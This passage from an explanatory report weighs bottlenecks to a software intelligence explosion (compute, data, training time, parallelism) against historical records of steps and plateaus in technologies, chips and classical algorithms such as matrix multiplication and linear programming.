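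That history is evidence against a strict bottleneck, but it is weaker evidence about a fixed stock of chips, because larger training runs may have made new scale-dependent improvements available. Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale.

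Davidson also points out that a laboratory needs only one way to improve AI without large experiments. For instance, it might build better tools around an existing model or have models generate their own training data. The method would still have to improve AI enough, and the gains from some of these methods could run out early.

His best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1, and he expects computation to become a serious bottleneck only late in an explosion. But the formula implies that computation could slow research more in the early stages than he suggests. With 1,000 times the labour, research is 32 times as fast if σ is 1, but only 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year.

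### Running short of data

Language models learned mostly from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a model that is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way round the shortage of data. A model generates its own attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and the model learns from the ones that succeed. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an AI agent can change some code, run it and measure whether training got faster. Biology suits it less well, because experiments on living cells are slow, expensive and often ambiguous. An AI laboratory might therefore improve its models' AI research skills rapidly without similar gains elsewhere. The method also partly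 replaces the shortage of data with a shortage of compute, because generating and checking millions of attempts takes a lot of computation.

Better algorithms could ease the data shortage too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has had the same effect as more data. If so, data need not become a bottleneck. People learn from far less text than language models do, so a large improvement is probably possible. But nobody knows how to build a model that learns as efficiently as a person, and finding out may be a very hard step.

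### Waiting for training runs

Each new leading model still needs about three months of training. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If a new algorithm halves the computation that a model needs, the laboratory can train an equally good model in half the time.

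By his median estimate, software has to double five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the laboratory needs a sixth doubling, which it uses to halve the training time. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20% longer. If one doubling of software would otherwise have been enough, the laboratory now needs two, so training time matters most in the fastest scenarios.

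This calculation assumes that laboratories have already been shortening their training runs as research sped up. Davidson also simulated a laboratory that automates its research suddenly, when training runs still take 100 days. In one version, software takes 16 months to reach the point where the equations give infinite efficiency, compared with 5 months if improvements take effect at once. If training runs start at 30 days instead, software takes 10 months.

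Both calculations depend on the laboratory being able to spread a smaller training run over just as many chips. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why this might fail. Some computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so extra chips don't shorten that sequence, though faster chips would. Laboratories can avoid some of the waiting by improving a model after its main training, but as Chan and colleagues note, nobody knows how far that can go.

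Trammell argues that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once is also limited. Better tools for dividing up the work and combining the results raise this limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of automated researchers, it makes no difference. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises too slowly, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

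Automated researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can read each other's code and records immediately. Trammell expects this to raise the limit a lot when AI takes over the research, but only once. He suggests measuring the limit by giving the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents until adding more stops helping.

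In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham considered bottlenecks in data, computation and experiments. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why the slower of two improvements sets the pace

Human labour can also be the scarce input, as in Tadepalli's model of capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency. The table uses his formula to show how many times as fast research is with different amounts of AI labour as with people alone. AI labour is given as a multiple of the human research staff.

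| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the staff | AI labour 100 times the staff | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, making it ten times as efficient raises research speed only from 4.3 to 5.5, because people still have to do the rest. When AI labour is worth ten times the staff, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% without making it more efficient adds almost nothing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. An explosion therefore requires each doubling of cumulative research input to at least double both the supply of AI labour and the maximum speed that the human-only tasks allow.

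Efficiency is the slower of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. It is also the more uncertain, because published estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten. Knowing its true rate of improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

Tadepalli bases his estimate for capability on METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a task takes a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This assumption is reasonable only if the remaining tasks are just longer versions of the ones AI can already do.

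The model counts the chips that run automated researchers but not those that run experiments. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing what to study. A shortage of experiments would make an explosion less likely than the 49% in his simulations, and superhuman judgement would make it more likely.

### Hard steps that need large experiments

Faster researchers help least when a hard step also needs a lot of experiments. In a variant of the earlier example, each of the ten easy steps still doubles the speed of thinking, and the hard step would still take 1,000 years at the original speed. But a fixed share of the work on every step consists of experiments that faster thinking can't speed up.

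| Share of work that is experiments | Time for the ten easy steps | Time for the hard step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 1% | 2.1 years | 11 years |
| 10% | 2.8 years | 101 years |
| 50% | 6.0 years | 500 years |

A 1% share adds only about a month in total to the easy steps, which a laboratory would hardly notice, but it adds ten years to the hard step.

More chips would help if the experiments can run in parallel. With a 10% share, the hard step needs 100 years of experiments on the original chips. If the stock of chips for experiments grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has recently, the laboratory could finish them in about four years instead of 100. This would no longer be a software intelligence explosion, because it would depend on adding chips.

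Better judgement about what to test can speed up research even when a shortage of compute means that faster thinking can't. Suppose that only one of 1,000 possible designs works, and that testing each one occupies all of a laboratory's chips for a month. Testing them in random order takes about 42 years on average. Researchers who think faster but choose no better take just as long, while researchers who can narrow the list to 20 designs that include the working one take less than a year on average.

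Narrowing the list is risky if all the researchers are copies of one model, because they are likely to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If the working design isn't among the 20, the laboratory spends 20 months testing them and still has 980 designs left to test.

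## Steps and plateaus in hardware and other technologies

Most of the hard steps discussed so far came from invented examples. Records of real technologies, some covering more than a century, show how often progress stops and how it resumes.

### Step And Wait

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) tested directly whether technologies improve smoothly or in steps. They followed 25 technologies for lighting, batteries, screens, printers, data storage and data transfer, for a total of 804 technology-years (a technology-year is one technology in one year). They recorded each technology's best product on sale each year, judged by the feature that mattered most to buyers, such as light per watt for lamps.

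Their model, called Step And Wait, forecasts that performance will stay flat for a while and then jump. It estimates a typical wait and a typical step size for each technology, relying more on the other technologies if this one has taken few steps so far. It then adjusts both estimates for five other factors, such as the year of introduction and the number of competing technologies:

expected wait = typical wait for this technology × e^(combined effect of the other factors)

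The formula for step size has the same form. If a technology usually improves by 50% every four years, the forecast is no improvement for four years, then a 50% jump, then no improvement for another four years.

Sood and his co-authors compared this with eight other models. One was an exponential curve, the form of Moore's law. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Three were S-curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Two produced steps, one was a linear regression, and the simplest was a forecast of no change.

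Each model was fitted to the data up to 2004 and used to forecast 2005 to 2009. The table gives the median error on a logarithmic scale, where 0.13 means a forecast was off by about 14% and 0.45 means about 57%.

| Model | Error without the other factors | Error with them |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta (steps) | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic (S-curve) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
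| Bass (S-curve) | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz (S-curve) | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II (steps) | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential (Moore's law) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.55 |

Step And Wait did best, and the forecast of no change came second, beating every curve. Most of these technologies improved so little in five years that assuming no progress worked better than extrapolating it. Much of Step And Wait's success therefore comes from predicting plateaus. It was best or tied for best on ten technologies, and on five of those its error rounded to 0.00, presumably because it forecast no improvement and there was none. The other two step models did no better overall than the S-curves, so including steps is not enough to make a model forecast well.

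The plateaus differ enormously in length:

| Technology | Typical improvement per step | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 1.1 times | 19.7 years |
| Optical storage | 3.6 times | 10.8 years |
| Laser printers | 2.3 times | 5.2 years |
| LCD screens | 1.6 times | 3.3 years |
| Wireless data transfer | 6.2 times | 2.7 years |
| Magnetic storage | 1.4 times | 1.3 years |

Some of these plateaus have causes other than hard steps. A company may have a better lamp in the laboratory for years before it sells one, and Sood and colleagues mention production constraints, agreements between competitors and regulation as reasons the best product on sale may not change.

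Waits between steps tend to get shorter as a technology matures, which is the opposite of what we would expect if researchers usually found the easy gains first and then got stuck. Each earlier step multiplies the expected wait by about 0.94, so after ten more steps the expected wait is a little over half as long. The steps also get slightly smaller, but that effect is too weak to distinguish from chance. Across the 25 technologies, those with longer waits tended to have somewhat smaller steps, although a technology's own history of long waits did predict larger steps once the model had allowed for the other factors.

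This is evidence against a pattern of easy gains followed by long stalls, but only in calendar time. Suppose each step takes 20% more research than the last, while the number of researchers grows by 30% between steps. Each wait is then about 8% shorter than the last, even though the steps are getting harder. Sood and his co-authors had no data on research spending, so they could not rule this out. Another of their results suggests that effort matters a good deal. Each additional competing technology in a market lengthened the expected wait by about 50%, which fits their hypothesis that rival technologies divide a limited supply of money and researchers.

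### How common are large jumps?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for abrupt improvements in technology, the opposite of plateaus. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the group collected suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly and found historical data for 38 trends. It measured each jump by how many years early it arrived. For example, if a record stands at 600 and has been rising by two a year, and a new record of 800 comes five years later, then a hundred years of progress has happened in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

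They called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced all 14 of the large, robust jumps. These jumps accounted for on average 14% of a trend's total progress, so even here most progress came in other ways. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and they treat their figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately examined 50 technologies and found big discontinuities in 12. Its author supposes that a third of those might pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8% of technologies, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends.

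Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events, several of which did not need a sudden advance in the underlying technology. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could set a record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles. At 30 miles an hour, the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it had had the range. As in Bostrom's example of a system with two parts, anyone who had followed aircraft separately from ships could have predicted the jump.

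Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, are a better example of a hard step followed by easy ones. The first, discovered in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvin. Researchers slowly found others that worked at higher temperatures, but a theory from 1957 seemed to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a new kind of material that worked at roughly that temperature. A related material worked above 90 kelvin in 1987, and by 1988 the record was about 125. AI Impacts puts the rate of progress at 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 material and 5.7 afterwards.

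Korzekwa (2022) suggests in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that bursts of this kind are common. Telecommunications performance doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards. The peak intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years until 1945, but after the laser was invented in 1960 it doubled every six months for over 15 years. Korzekwa did not check his patterns rigorously, and he thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. He also names Moore's law as an obvious exception, since computer hardware has improved smoothly through several changes of technology.

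None of this evidence measures how common plateaus are. Under AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, if a trend stalls for a hundred years and then makes up all the lost progress at once, the jump counts as zero. The results would therefore omit a century-long delay at a hard step if progress then caught up with its old trend.

A record can also stand for a long time because nobody wanted to break it. The Egyptians built a pyramid 146.5 metres tall, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. By many measures, no larger ship appeared for about forty years. Builders probably could have broken both records sooner if they had seen a reason to.

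### The relay behind Moore's law

There has always been demand for faster chips, so a plateau in chip progress is more likely to mean that the next step was hard. Several of the methods behind that progress have had long plateaus, although the overall trend has not.

The first of these was the shrinking of transistors according to rules that Robert Dennard and others at IBM published in 1974. Reducing every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by 30% lets twice as many transistors fit on the chip. Each one switches about 1.4 times as fast and uses half as much power, so the chip produces no more heat than before. For about thirty years this "Dennard scaling" made chips faster as well as denser.

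It ended in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. At a constant voltage, the same 30% shrink with the same increase in speed doubles the heat. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 66 million cycles a second in 1993 to 3.8 billion in 2004, nearly 60 times as many. Twenty years later, the fastest could briefly reach 6.2 billion, only 1.6 times as many as in 2004.

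Clock speed has stayed close to a plateau ever since, but computing as a whole has kept improving. Transistors kept shrinking, and designers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. The added processors helped only with work that a program could divide among them. Training a neural network is very easy to divide because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers.

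The shrinking itself then ran into a hard step. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and the narrowest line they can print in one exposure is about

0.25 × wavelength ÷ aperture of the lens

By the early 2000s, chipmakers were using ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres to print circuits. Japanese researchers had already shown in the 1980s that they could print with extreme ultraviolet light, whose wavelength is 13.5 nanometres. The industry hoped to use it in factories by the mid-2000s, but production did not begin until about 2018. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machines need a vacuum and mirrors instead of lenses. Making the light bright enough took especially long. The method that eventually worked fires a laser at some 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second.

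In the meantime, chipmakers found other ways to print narrower lines:

| Method | In production from about | Wavelength (nm) | Aperture | Narrowest line in theory (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraviolet light through air | Early 2000s | 193 | 0.93 | 52 |
| The same light through water | 2007 | 193 | 1.35 | 36 |
| Through water, with two exposures | 2010 | 193 | 1.35 | 18 |
| Extreme ultraviolet light | 2018 | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10 |

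Water between the lens and the chip makes a larger aperture possible, and a second exposure can print lines in the gaps left by the first. Each extra exposure costs money and has to line up almost perfectly with the one before, so these methods were worse than extreme ultraviolet light would have been. But they were available, and they kept transistors shrinking during the decade or more that extreme ultraviolet light was delayed. The number of transistors per chip therefore didn't reveal the delay.

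### Fewer bits per number

Since about 2012, smaller transistors have supplied only a modest part of the gains in AI chips. NVIDIA, whose chips train and run most AI models, has published its own breakdown of these gains. *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (Hot Chips, 2023), a talk at a chip design conference, reports that the speed of a single chip at running AI models increased 1,000-fold in ten years. A later version, in slides published by the National Academies, puts the increase at about 5,000-fold in twelve years.

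| Source of the gain | Over ten years | Over twelve years |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 16 | 32 |
| More arithmetic per instruction | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Larger chips | – | 2 |
| All together | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The largest gain came from storing each number less precisely. AI chips used to calculate with 32 bits per number, but neural networks turned out to need much less precision. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) dates NVIDIA's first hardware for 16-bit arithmetic to 2016 and its first for 4-bit arithmetic to 2024. The paper finds that halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed.

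The gain from using fewer bits has to run out, because only two more halvings are possible after four bits, to two bits and then to one. If each doubled the speed, chips would become four times as fast, compared with the 32 times that fewer bits have already contributed. That gain also depends on models still working with such crude numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the number of bits can go on falling. NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, is more optimistic. In NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, he expects more gains from simpler number formats and from skipping zeros, though he agrees that smaller transistors now contribute less.

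Part of the gain from doing more arithmetic per instruction also came in a single large step. In 2017 NVIDIA added units called Tensor Cores, which multiply small tables of numbers instead of individual pairs. The first version did 64 multiplications and additions in each clock cycle. Del Sozzo and his co-authors estimate that these units and the 16-bit hardware together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Later versions handle larger tables, but a company can switch from single numbers to tables only once.

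### How separate steps make a smooth curve

The smooth trend in chips is the product of many gains that came at different times, with some sources of improvement stuck while others advanced. The table shows what would happen if efficiency doubled five times a decade on average and this progress came from one, five or fifty sources, each producing one step a decade at a random time.

| Number of sources | Gain from each step | Chance of a year with no improvement | Standard deviation of doublings per decade |
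|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 times | 90% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2 times | 61% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 1.07 times | 0.7% | 0.7 |

With one source of growth, nearly every year is part of a plateau. With fifty, a flat year comes less than once a century, although each source is still flat most of the time. If one source reached a hard step and never improved again, total growth would fall by 20% with five sources but by only 2% with fifty, which is too little to notice.

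NVIDIA's figures give a rough idea of how much one source of gains can matter. A thousandfold gain in ten years is a doubling every year. If transistors had not shrunk over the decade, the other sources would still have produced a 400-fold gain, or 82% a year. That calculation understates the loss, because smaller transistors made room for the new arithmetic units. Without the gains from using fewer bits and skipping zeros, the total would have been about 31-fold, or 41% a year. Growth over the next decade might be similar if these two sources gave no further gains, the others did as well as before, and nobody found a replacement.

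A curve stays smooth in this way only if the sources of improvement are independent. Engineers could design chips for 16-bit numbers without first having extreme ultraviolet light. If every other improvement had depended on that light, the whole industry would have had to wait until 2018. A smooth record in hardware is therefore decent evidence that progress there had many independent sources, but it provides very little evidence about whether the individual steps were equally hard.

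### The rising cost of a steady trend

Moore's law also stayed steady because the industry kept spending more on it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over those doublings, so each one took about 15% more researchers than the one before. If the industry had kept its original research staff, and those researchers had stayed equally productive in other respects, each doubling would have taken longer than the last. Density would have doubled only about ten times, making chips about a thousand times as dense instead of two million times.

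The same numbers give an estimate of the returns to research, *r*. Density doubled 21 times while research input doubled a little over four times, so *r* is about 5, higher than any of the estimates for software that Eth and Davidson collected. Ideas for better chips got harder to find, but slowly compared with how much the chips improved. If AI systems did this research, and denser chips meant proportionally more AI systems, progress could accelerate, although each generation would still have to wait for factories to make the new chips. The estimate of *r* is a less reliable guide to the future than it looks, because it averages over forty years and the rules that made shrinking transistors so rewarding stopped holding partway through.

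An average of this kind cannot show how difficulty varied from one step to the next. If one doubling took five times as much research as its neighbours, but chipmakers anticipated this and put five times as many people on it, the doubling would arrive on time and the curve would look normal. A steady trend shows that effort kept up with difficulty, which may have risen smoothly or in large jumps.

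Chipmakers could hire more engineers to get past a hard step because engineers were plentiful and a growing market paid for them. In a software intelligence explosion, a laboratory has no extra labor to add once all its AI systems are working on the hard step. A step that would not have visibly slowed Moore's law could therefore cause a long plateau in software progress.

### How fast chips are improving now

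Del Sozzo and his co-authors measured progress in 102 NVIDIA data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. They used a 16-bit number format wherever the hardware allowed, so their figures exclude the gains from smaller formats.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Price at launch | 15% | 5.0 years |
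| Power use | 5% | 15 years |

If chip speed grows 62% a year, it increases about 48-fold in eight years. NVIDIA reports a 1,000-fold increase from 2016 to 2024, but it compared 16-bit arithmetic on the old chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the new one and counted the benefit of skipping zeros. Those two changes account for about three of the ten doublings in NVIDIA's figure.

The single large step in 2017 does not seem to explain the whole trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that 16-bit speed per chip in leading AI supercomputers grew at almost the same rate, 60% a year, from 2019 to March 2025. Speed per dollar grew by 36% a year and energy efficiency by 34%. Epoch AI's older estimates were lower, at 36% a year for speed and 30% for speed per dollar. Del Sozzo and his co-authors attribute the difference partly to Epoch AI including many chips that AI developers seldom use.

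Better chips account for only part of the growth in hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If each chip becomes about 1.6 times as fast each year, the number of chips sold must also be growing about 1.6-fold a year. The chip technology loop would make each chip faster, but the number of chips depends on factories.

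The slowest-growing part of a chip may matter most. The ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, has grown by about a third each year. After ten years at that rate, a chip has to do roughly 17 times as much arithmetic on each piece of data to stay busy. If a program can't do this, the chip waits for data, and faster arithmetic no longer helps. Fifty sources of faster arithmetic would then keep peak speed rising smoothly while the program's speed stayed on a plateau.

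So far, engineers have found ways to do more with the same chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

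## Steps and plateaus in classical algorithms

Classical algorithms, the procedures computers use for well-defined problems such as sorting a list, are a cleaner test of the efficiency ladder than chips, because the problem stays the same for decades, each improvement has a date, and anyone can calculate how large the improvement was.

Putting a million names in alphabetical order by comparing every name with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, sorts small groups and merges them into larger ones, and it needs at most 19 million comparisons. This single step reduces the number of comparisons about 26,000-fold. The reduction is only 56-fold for a thousand names but 17 million-fold for a billion, so the size of the step depends heavily on the size of the problem.

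### How often algorithms improve

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) is the widest survey. It used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to identify 113 algorithm families, each made up of all the algorithms for one problem. A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered the rate at which the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem. The average family had eight algorithms, but only 1.4 of them improved on the original in this sense. If people had worked on a typical problem for fifty years, that would be one improvement about every 35 years.

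About half of the families improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% improved so much that people could use them for entirely new purposes. Sherry and Thompson also compared the gains with those from hardware over the same period:

| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million items | 15% | 30% |
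| 1 billion items | 28% | 43% |

On small problems, then, most users gained more from buying a new computer than from all the work on algorithms.

These figures leave out any improvement that makes a program, say, five times as fast on problems of every size, because it doesn't change the rate of growth. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked mostly at the performance of real programs, where such improvements do count, and found much smoother progress. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale for four decades, roughly half of it from better hardware. (A player rated 50 points above an opponent should score about 57%.) Some programs for mixed integer programming, a kind of planning problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers, doubled in speed every year. In competitions for solvers of Boolean satisfiability, the logic problem mentioned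 earlier, performance rose by only 5–15% a year.

The two studies don't really conflict. A working program combines dozens of techniques, and as with chips, many small gains at different times add up to a smooth curve. Sherry and Thompson isolated the rarer changes that contribute to that curve.

Grace found that gains from algorithms had been 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, a suspiciously close match for two apparently separate kinds of research. Hanson's essay *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* suggests that researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need faster computers to explore most of them. If so, progress in algorithms would slow down on a fixed stock of chips. Hanson's suggestion can't be the whole explanation, though, since some improvements need only mathematics.

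### Matrix multiplication

Neural networks multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The usual method of multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes *n*³ multiplications of single numbers. If each matrix is cut into quarters, the method amounts to eight multiplications of one quarter by another.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two square matrices, each split into quarters, using seven multiplications of quarters instead of eight, but with more additions. Each quarter is itself a matrix, so the same method works on the quarters, and on their quarters. With 1,024 rows, the matrices can be split ten times, and the number of multiplications falls from 8¹⁰, or 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, or 282 million. In general, the work grows as *n* to the power of 2.807 instead of 3, where *n* is the number of rows.

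Since then, theorists have tried to lower this exponent. The table adds OpenAI's results to the record compiled by Zadeh (2026) in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*. The last column gives cumulative progress as a share of the distance from 3 to 2.25, which turned out to be the lowest possible value.

| Year | Exponent | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
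| 1969 | 2.807 | 25.7% |
| 1978 | 2.796 | 27.2% |
| 1979 | 2.780 | 29.3% |
| 1981 | 2.522 | 63.7% |
| 1982 | 2.496 | 67.3% |
| 1986 | 2.479 | 69.5% |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 83.3% |
| 2012 | 2.3729 | 83.6% |
| 2025 | 2.3713 | 83.8% |
| August 2026 | 2.3712 | 83.8% |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | 98.9% |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 100% |

The first 21 years covered five sixths of the distance, and the next 36 covered about half a percent. AI did not immediately end that plateau. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the exponent by 0.00016. It used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and refines programs, to get more out of the existing method. In early October, Zadeh lowered the exponent by another 0.00002 by adjusting 212,820 numbers in the same method at once. For matrices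 with a million rows, that second gain corresponds to about 0.02% fewer operations.

OpenAI's internal model dropped the method and started from the multiplication of polynomials (expressions such as 3 + 2*z* + *z*²). The original argument proved that a better algorithm exists without constructing one. By the end of October, a human researcher had turned the argument into an explicit construction. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) explains this construction with fairly simple algebra.

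Say we want to multiply a polynomial *A* by each of *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on up to *P*₍c+1₎. Instead of doing *c* + 1 multiplications, multiply *A* by the *c* differences *P*₁ − *zP*₂, *P*₂ − *zP*₃ and so on. If we shift the results suitably and add them up, everything cancels except the first and last products, and we can work out the others from those. The cancellation also leaves a gap in the sum, with enough room for part of one more product. So *c* multiplications yield *c* + 2 results, and each input is only one term longer than before. Repeating this in many variables gives matrix multiplication with any exponent above

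1.5 × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/*c*)

At *c* = 10 this is 2.367, lower than anything people had found in 57 years. At *c* = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 2.25 as *c* grows. Pass's other tools are mostly decades old, including one from 1980 for removing a temporary extra variable. This supports Byrnes's view that a valuable idea can be simple and still go unnoticed for a long time.

### Fewer steps but no faster

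None of the algorithms that have lowered the exponent since Strassen's has made computers multiply matrices faster. Pass calls his version "galactic", meaning that it would be faster only on impractically large inputs. If it needed a trillion times *n*^2.25 operations (an invented figure that may be too low), it would overtake Strassen's method at about 10²¹ rows, and nobody could store a matrix that size.

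Even Strassen's method has limited use. It needs 18 additions of matrix quarters where the usual method needs four, and on modern chips fetching the numbers from memory can take longer than multiplying them. Programs that use it tend to stop after one or two rounds, which saves at most 23% of the multiplications.

The practical gains came from programs that used the hardware more efficiently. In 2020 Charles Leiserson and colleagues multiplied two matrices with 4,096 rows each on a single computer with 18 processor cores. A simple Python program took seven hours. They rewrote it in a faster language, divided the work among the cores, rearranged it so that the chip fetched data less often, and used the chip's instructions for doing several calculations at once. The final version took 0.41 seconds, about 60,000 times faster, although the exponent was 3 throughout.

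A plateau in the exponent was therefore no obstacle to faster multiplication, and the end of the plateau has not sped it up.

### Linear programming

A bakery that wants to earn as much as possible from limited flour and oven time faces a small linear programming problem. It must choose quantities that maximise a total, and each limit applies to a simple sum. Airlines and refineries solve versions with millions of quantities.

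George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, treats the possible plans as a many-sided solid and moves along its edges from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner is better. It usually works very well, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which it visits an exponential number of corners. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the ellipsoid method always finishes in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In practice it was slower than the simplex method. Narendra Karmarkar's interior-point method of 1984 had a similar guarantee and was fast enough to use.

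Meanwhile, the programs people use in practice kept getting faster. Robert Bixby, who co-founded two leading solver companies, estimated the gains from 1988 to 2004, and Thorsten Koch and colleagues estimated them for 2001 to 2020.

| Period | Gain from algorithms | Time for algorithms to double in speed | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2004 | 3,300 times | 1.4 years | 1,600 times |
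| 2001–2020 | 9 times | About 6 years | 20 times |

The table exaggerates the slowdown that makes it look as if the easy gains came first. Koch's average leaves out the problems that the old programs could not solve in a reasonable time, and the new programs improved most on those.

Theorists, meanwhile, didn't know whether a strongly polynomial algorithm existed, meaning one where the number of arithmetic operations depends only on how many quantities and limits the problem has. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the guarantee for the ellipsoid method also depends on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. With longer numbers, the method may need more operations, and each operation takes longer. The question stayed open until OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm on 24 November 2026.

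On the same day, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Warren Hirsch had asked in 1957 whether the number of edges on the shortest route between two corners of the solid is always at most the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%, so some polynomial limit could still have held. OpenAI's model constructed solids for which no polynomial limit is enough. Therefore, no version of the simplex method that visits only exact corners can have a polynomial guarantee.

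Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, thinks this result has limited practical relevance. The smallest solid in the proof appears to have 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions. Real solvers also don't stick to exact corners, because they shift the problem's limits slightly to avoid getting stuck. She and her co-authors had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time.

The strongly polynomial algorithm is unlikely to speed up solvers soon either. They generally store each number in 64 bits, so their users don't need a guarantee that holds for numbers of any length. Later benefits are still possible, since Karmarkar's practical algorithm came only five years after Khachiyan's proof for the ellipsoid method.

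### What it means that AI ended these plateaus

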